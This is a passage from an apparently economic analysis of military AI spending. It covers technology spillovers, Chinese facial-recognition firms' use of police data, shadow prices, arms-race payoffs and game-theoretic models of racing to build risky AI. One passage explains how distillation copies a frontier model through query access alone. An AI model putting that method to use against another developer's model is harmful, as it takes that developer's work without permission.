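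Some spillovers took decades. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had worked on driverless vans for the program and kept working on them afterward. In 1995 one of their vehicles steered itself for about 98 percent of a drive across the United States. Fully driverless taxis opened to the general public in Phoenix only in 2020, 37 years after the program began. A study that followed productivity for 15 years would have missed these taxis.

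### What would have been invented anyway

Crediting SAGE with core memory, or DARPA with driverless taxis, assumes that nobody else would have developed them. That is almost certainly wrong for core memory, because Jan Rajchman at the electronics company RCA designed a similar memory at about the same time, and An Wang at Harvard had already patented a related use of magnetic cores. Without the Air Force's money, computers would probably have had core memory a little later.

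A program that speeds up an invention should get credit only for the time it saved. Suppose an invention is worth $5 billion a year to the economy for 20 years, and someone else would have made it two years later without the program. The program's contribution is $10 billion, not the full $100 billion that an advocate might claim as a spillover.

Military funding may deserve more credit for driverless vehicles. Private investors in the 1980s had little reason to pay for the research, since no product was in sight, so military funding could have sped up development by more than a year or two. But later progress also depended on cheaper sensors, faster chips and digital maps, most of which came from elsewhere. An analyst has to decide how much of the final value to attribute to the early work, and a history of the technology can only narrow the range of plausible answers.

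### Police data and Chinese AI companies

The closest evidence on AI procurement comes from policing. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. A company that wins a police contract often gets access to street-camera video, and it can use the video, or a model trained on it, in commercial products such as systems that track shoppers through a store.

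Beraja and colleagues identified more than 7,800 companies, matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and counted the new software each company registered. Winning a contract can help a company by bringing in money or political connections as well as data. To isolate the value of data, they compared companies whose first police contract came from an area with many high-resolution cameras per person with those whose first came from an area with few.

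The companies with access to more data released about 1.9 more commercial products over three years, a 20 percent increase on their earlier level. They also released 2.9 more products for government customers, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work. The two groups had not diverged before the contracts, and the result held when the researchers allowed for differences in the companies' size, age and funding.

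Data explained only part of the increase in commercial output. Companies with contracts in areas with few cameras also increased their output, by about 5.8 products over the same period. If the contracts caused all of that growth, access to more data accounts for about a quarter of the total increase. But some of these companies may have won contracts because they were about to grow. Counting products also doesn't measure their value, and the software that classified them by customer got about 28 percent of its test cases wrong, though stricter settings gave similar results.

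A military contract may provide data that is less useful commercially than street surveillance footage. Images of faces on a street can help a company develop software that recognizes faces in a shop, but recordings of submarines have little commercial value. Battlefield video from drones is probably somewhere in between, since it could help a company that inspects pipelines or searches for missing hikers. Surveillance also reduces the privacy of the people it records, and an appraisal that counted the commercial software but ignored this harm would be too favorable.

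### When private companies lead

SAGE's builders had few other customers for such large computers. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that the military's most advanced systems, by contrast, depend on frontier models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. AI technology now flows mainly from civilian to military use.

Commercial AI development weakens most of the ways in which defense spending used to help the rest of the economy. Commercial customers and investors already pay the fixed costs of training frontier models. Developers no longer need military orders to reach mass production, and programmers learn about AI at companies and universities before they see a defense project. If a company spends $10 billion on a model it would have built anyway and the Pentagon pays $500 million to use it, the model's civilian benefits are not spillovers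 from the Pentagon's money.

The same caution applies to the $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI computing. Much of that would buy equipment similar to what private data centers use. The spending might even produce negative spillovers if the extra demand made chips or power more expensive for everyone else.

Defense money can still advance civilian technology where the military needs something before civilians will pay for it. Military drones have to work when an enemy jams their radio links, and AI models in the field have to run on small computers without a network connection. Mines, ships and farms have some of the same problems. The Pentagon has requested $4.5 billion for software that lets machines work together. That software is a more plausible source of spillovers than a bulk order of finished drones, but civilians could still gain almost nothing if it stays secret or works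 only with one military's equipment.

The military also gains from civilian research, because it can buy a model for a small fraction of what it cost to develop. The program's lower price already reflects that saving, so adding it as a spillover would count it twice.

### Spillovers that help a rival

Knowledge spreads across borders, and when states compete, some of it reaches their rivals. Moretti and colleagues found that government-funded R&D abroad raised private R&D in the same industry at home. The effect was strongest between countries with similar technology, where a 10 percent increase in foreign government-funded R&D was associated with about 9 percent more private R&D at home. Between countries with similar incomes, the increase was 1.5 percent.

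The sample consists of OECD members, most of them American allies, so the US government might count a stronger German chemical industry, for example, as a benefit to the alliance. The estimates don't cover China or Russia, and secrecy and export controls may make spillovers to those countries smaller.

In AI, knowledge can also leak through the product itself. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model, the teacher, collects the answers and trains another model, the student, to give similar ones. The developer needs only query access to the teacher, not its weights.

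Elbaum calls distillation a major reason why Chinese models have nearly caught up. He cites a public ranking in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026. But he doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own research, and the gap could have narrowed without any copying. He also cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable student model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. That comparison understates the cost of distillation, because the Stanford team started from Llama, which Meta had already paid to train, and taught it to imitate an OpenAI model.

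A rival's use of research harms the country that paid for it only when the knowledge makes the rival more dangerous or shortens a lead that was helping to deter it. If Chinese hospitals use an American discovery to diagnose cancer earlier, Americans are no worse off. But suppose a program brings $500 million a year in civilian spillovers at home, while leaks raise the yearly chance of attack by 0.02 percentage points. With $5 trillion at stake, the leaks have an expected cost of $1 billion a year, twice the civilian benefit. An analyst who has already included this effect in p1 would double-count it by also subtracting it as a negative spillover.

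Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers in AI companies and to arrange a period of exclusive military access before the most capable models go on sale. Releasing the models later would delay distillation, but also their civilian benefits.

Suppose a new model would be worth $20 billion a year to American companies and households, and the lead it provides is worth $10 billion a year in deterrence. Each month that public release is delayed to give the military exclusive use costs about $1.7 billion in civilian value. If rivals catch up only through distillation, a month's delay extends the lead by about a month, worth roughly $0.8 billion. If rivals also make progress on their own, the delay gains less. On these figures, the exclusive period costs more than it gains unless the military can do something valuable with the model in the meantime, such as repairing its own software before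 rivals have a similar tool.

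## Opportunity costs and the costs of rivalry

When the military keeps a new AI model to itself for a month, civilians lose a month's use of it, but no defense budget lists that loss. A budget records what the government pays for researchers, chips and electricity, but an appraisal has to value them at their shadow prices, meaning what each would have been worth in its best other use.

### From the budget to the true cost

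A market price is a reasonable first guess at a shadow price, because a company that pays a researcher $1 million a year presumably expects at least that much in return. The shadow price is higher if other people benefit from the work without paying for it, as they do from much civilian research. It is also higher if sellers ration what they have. Suppose a utility can connect ten new data centers a year at a fixed charge and has 30 applicants. A military data center that takes one of those places may displace a project whose owner would have paid far more than the charge.

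The $10 billion program in the worked example had an opportunity cost of $13 billion. The invented ratios below would produce that figure.

| Input | Budget | Value elsewhere per dollar spent | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | $4 billion | $1.50 | $6 billion |
| Chips and power | $4 billion | $1.25 | $5 billion |
| Everything else | $2 billion | $1.00 | $2 billion |

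The real ratios are hard to find, because companies publish what they spend but seldom what one more researcher or chip would have earned them. There are signs of scarcity, though. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

Shadow prices can also be lower than market prices. AEI, a Washington think tank, recommends bringing military purchases forward in a severe recession, when the people and factories involved might otherwise be idle. Salaries may also overstate what researchers contribute. *Defensive Hiring* finds that in industries where established firms spend more on R&D, fewer new firms appear and productivity grows more slowly, especially where researchers are scarce. If firms recruit partly to keep talent from competitors, as the paper argues, the opportunity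 cost of a government hiring one of those researchers is lower than the salary.

### Paying scientists more for the same research

Government demand can raise the prices of scarce inputs. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) examined American survey data on scientists' pay and found that a significant part of any increase in public R&D funding went into higher wages, because most R&D money goes to salaries and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. The effect was strongest in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a newspaper-style column on his paper, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers got no such raises. This contrast makes it more likely that defense money caused the increases.

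Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of R&D funding may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, funding credited with a dollar's worth of research bought only 67 to 77 cents' worth. Companies without government contracts also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research.

Raises used to recruit scientists for military research transfer money from taxpayers to scientists and do not make the country poorer. The country loses the research that the scientists would have done elsewhere. Suppose a government recruits 1,000 specialists from a field of 20,000 that cannot grow for several years. Military research expands, but every new recruit leaves another project, and total research stays the same. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticized American policy for subsidizing companies' demand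 for scientists without making sure that universities trained more.

Goolsbee's data predate modern AI. His argument should apply strongly to the few people who can lead the training of a frontier model, and weakly to ordinary programmers, whose numbers can grow faster.

### Taxes, debt and other uses of the money

Taxes add a further cost because they discourage some work and investment. If raising each dollar costs the economy an extra 20 cents, a $10 billion program costs another $2 billion. The program in the example had a net value of $2.5 billion a year, so this cost alone would reduce that value to $0.5 billion.

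Borrowing postpones the taxes and adds interest. According to AEI, the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 2 percent before the pandemic to 4.6 percent in February 2025. At the higher rate, $10 billion of debt costs $460 million a year instead of $200 million. AEI also notes a benefit, citing research by Carolin Pflueger and Pierre Yared that the dominant military power can usually borrow more cheaply than its rivals. The Netherlands lost that advantage to Britain after French armies invaded in 1795, and Britain lost it to the United States after the First World War. These shifts resulted from enormous wars, so they are a poor guide to how one more drone program would affect interest rates.

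What the program displaces depends on which budget is capped. If the defense total is fixed, the drones may displace missiles. The Department of War requested $6.1 billion for 1,429 Army PAC-3 interceptors, the missiles that Patriot batteries fire. At that price, about $4.3 million each, $10 billion would buy about 2,300 interceptors.

Suppose those interceptors would lower the yearly chance of attack to only 0.85 percent, rather than the drones' 0.8 percent, but would cut the loss in a war to $4.2 trillion. They would be worth $7.5 billion a year in deterrence and $6.8 billion in use, or $14.3 billion in total. If they needed fewer scarce inputs and had an opportunity cost of $10 billion, their net value before the cost of taxation would be $4.3 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for the drones. The government should then buy the interceptors, even though they deter less. But factories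 may be unable to deliver them soon. The department asked for another $19.6 billion to speed up production of 12 kinds of munition, partly by expanding factories.

Dispersed bases and cyber defense protect a country's forces without threatening anyone else's, so a rival has less reason to respond. Cyber defense is also useful every day.

If the ceiling is on research spending, the program may displace civilian research, which has much higher estimated returns. Military AI would compete with civilian research for people as well as money. If no other program is cut, taxpayers pay for the program, and the opportunity cost is what households and companies would have done with the money.

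### Whether companies have already paid

Private spending on AI infrastructure is far larger than any government's. Fitzgerald compiled the 2026 spending plans of four American companies.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
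| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

They spent more than $210 billion between July and September alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Some of the money goes to things other than AI, but the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI computing is still only about 6 percent of the total. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a Stanford University estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was close to $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs.

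Deterrence might therefore seem cheap for governments. A $500 million yearly license for a model that a company has already built pays for itself if it reduces the yearly risk of a $5 trillion attack by 0.01 percentage points. This reasoning holds for the cost of past research, because that money is already spent, whatever the military does.

Chips running a model for the military cannot serve other customers at the same time. The military also has to buy drones, training and secure data centers before it can use the model to threaten anyone. These costs can be many times the license fee.

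Rivals can also get AI cheaply. Brookings notes that Chinese models close to the frontier, with weights anyone can download, cost very little to obtain. A licensed model gives little advantage over a rival that has a similar one. Investment is also a poor measure of a lead. According to the Stanford figures, American private investment was 23 times China's, yet the measured gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk to a few percent by 2026.

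The arrangement also lasts only as long as companies keep paying for new models. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that investors are watching closely for signs that the spending will bring returns. If they lost patience, a government that depended on having the best model would have to finance the next one itself. A foreign government also risks another cut-off like the one in June 2026, which affected even American users because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time.

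### When the rival builds too

A rival can cancel a program's deterrent benefit by responding to it. In the worked example, spending $10 billion a year lowers the annual risk of attack from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. If the rival matches the program and the risk returns to 1 percent, each side spends $10 billion a year and gains no deterrence. The country's drones might still save $500 billion in a war, which is worth $5 billion a year at a 1 percent risk, but that leaves a net loss of $5 billion a year.

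Staying out can be worse if the rival builds anyway. Suppose that when only the rival builds, the country's risk rises to 1.2 percent, for an expected loss of $10 billion a year. With the budget as the opportunity cost, the country's yearly results are as follows.

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not build | 0 | −$10 billion |
| Country builds | +$4 billion | −$5 billion |

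Building is better in both columns. If the rival faces the same payoffs, both countries build and each loses $5 billion a year that it could have kept. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the table leaves out Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection that racing to build advanced AI makes the opponent more likely to race.

Let r0 be the chance that the rival builds if the country does not, and r1 the chance that it builds if the country does. Building is better when

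4 − 9·r1 > −10·r0

If the rival is certain to build with or without the program, building loses $5 billion and not building loses $10 billion. If the rival is certain to match the program, building is the better choice only if the chance that the rival would have built anyway is above 50 percent. If that chance is 20 percent, building is better as long as the chance that the rival matches the program is below 67 percent.

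Governments can badly misjudge r0. American scientists urged the government to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War partly because they feared that Germany would get one first. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a similar project to acquire AGI. Such a public recommendation could itself raise the chance that China starts its own project.

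Building can also be right when the rival's response does not cancel the benefit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ. If both countries add ten units of capability, each gains seven units of security when ψ is 0.3 and none when ψ is 1. ψ should be low for short-range drones that can sink an invasion fleet but cannot reach the other side's ports, so two neighbors could both buy them and be safer. It should be higher for long-range strike weapons.

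Fixed spending ratios can turn a small increase into a large one. AEI mentions that the United States could set its defense budget at, say, 180 percent of China's. If China answered each extra American dollar with 50 cents, the United States would have to add 90 cents more to restore the ratio, and an initial increase of $10 billion would eventually grow to $100 billion. If China answered with 60 cents, both budgets would grow without limit.

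The evidence on whether arms races lead to war is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe early studies that found war more likely after rapid arming, and later ones that found this only for some kinds of arms race. One later study found no added risk of war from short bursts of arming, and another found none in races that involved nuclear weapons or bitter rivals. Like the correlations for overseas troops, these are weak evidence of cause, because states arm when they expect war.

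If both sides lose by building, they have a reason to agree not to build. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why such agreements are rare. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see military secrets. This problem is particularly relevant to AI because the same systems serve civilian and military users. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that a race would also shift resources within AI toward less socially useful work.

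### Racing to the precipice

Rivals that hurry to build a dangerous technology may also cause an accident that harms them all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

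Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than a rival's win. It also adds ε to the danger of its own AI, which matters only if it wins, and the chance of that is 1/n. The two effects balance when

s = µ / (e·n)

If this exceeds 1, teams take every precaution and there is no disaster. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − s. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1, which means a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all precautions.

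| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. Knowledge also raises the risk, a result the paper calls surprising. A team that knows it is weak, or that a competitor is close behind, has more to gain by cutting corners.

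The percentages depend on the strong simplifying assumptions that teams choose their precautions only once, that they cannot make agreements, and that only the winner's precautions matter. The most useful result is the direction of each effect, although some of these directions change in later models.

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so the leading state does not always win. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory more certain. When states share information, those that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close cut precautions sharply. Making capabilities public is therefore safer than keeping them private, except when small leads are decisive. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a trailing state waits to catch up, rather than deploying a risky technology early, if the state is not very capable or the rivalry is only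 moderate.

### Restraint when rivals can respond

Competitors that can watch each other over time have more reason to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies is for firms to pace themselves. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information increases the danger, partly because teams move only once and so cannot reward restraint.

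*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that are unsure whether a rival will ever stop. If the doubt is large enough, both continue until disaster. Faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the gain from restraint. The starting point is a scenario in which three racing companies get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan adjusts the strength of competition in the model to fit those two figures, then calculates that limiting all three companies to the research pace best for them jointly would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent. If one company slows down alone, the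 others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost.

People playing a simplified race also react to their opponents. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed 338 participants who chose repeatedly between safe steps and faster, riskier ones. Contrary to its two main predictions, neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor a player's general attitude to risk made a significant difference. In a later exploratory analysis, the odds of a risky choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment does not test how people treat a disaster that would harm everyone.

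These models matter most for programs that speed up frontier AI, since buying coastal drones would barely affect the AI race. If a government's program raised the yearly chance of a $20 trillion AI disaster by 0.05 percentage points, the expected cost would be $10 billion a year, as much as the deterrence part in the worked example. A program could also lower the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, but that a cautious public competitor can sometimes improve the outcome.
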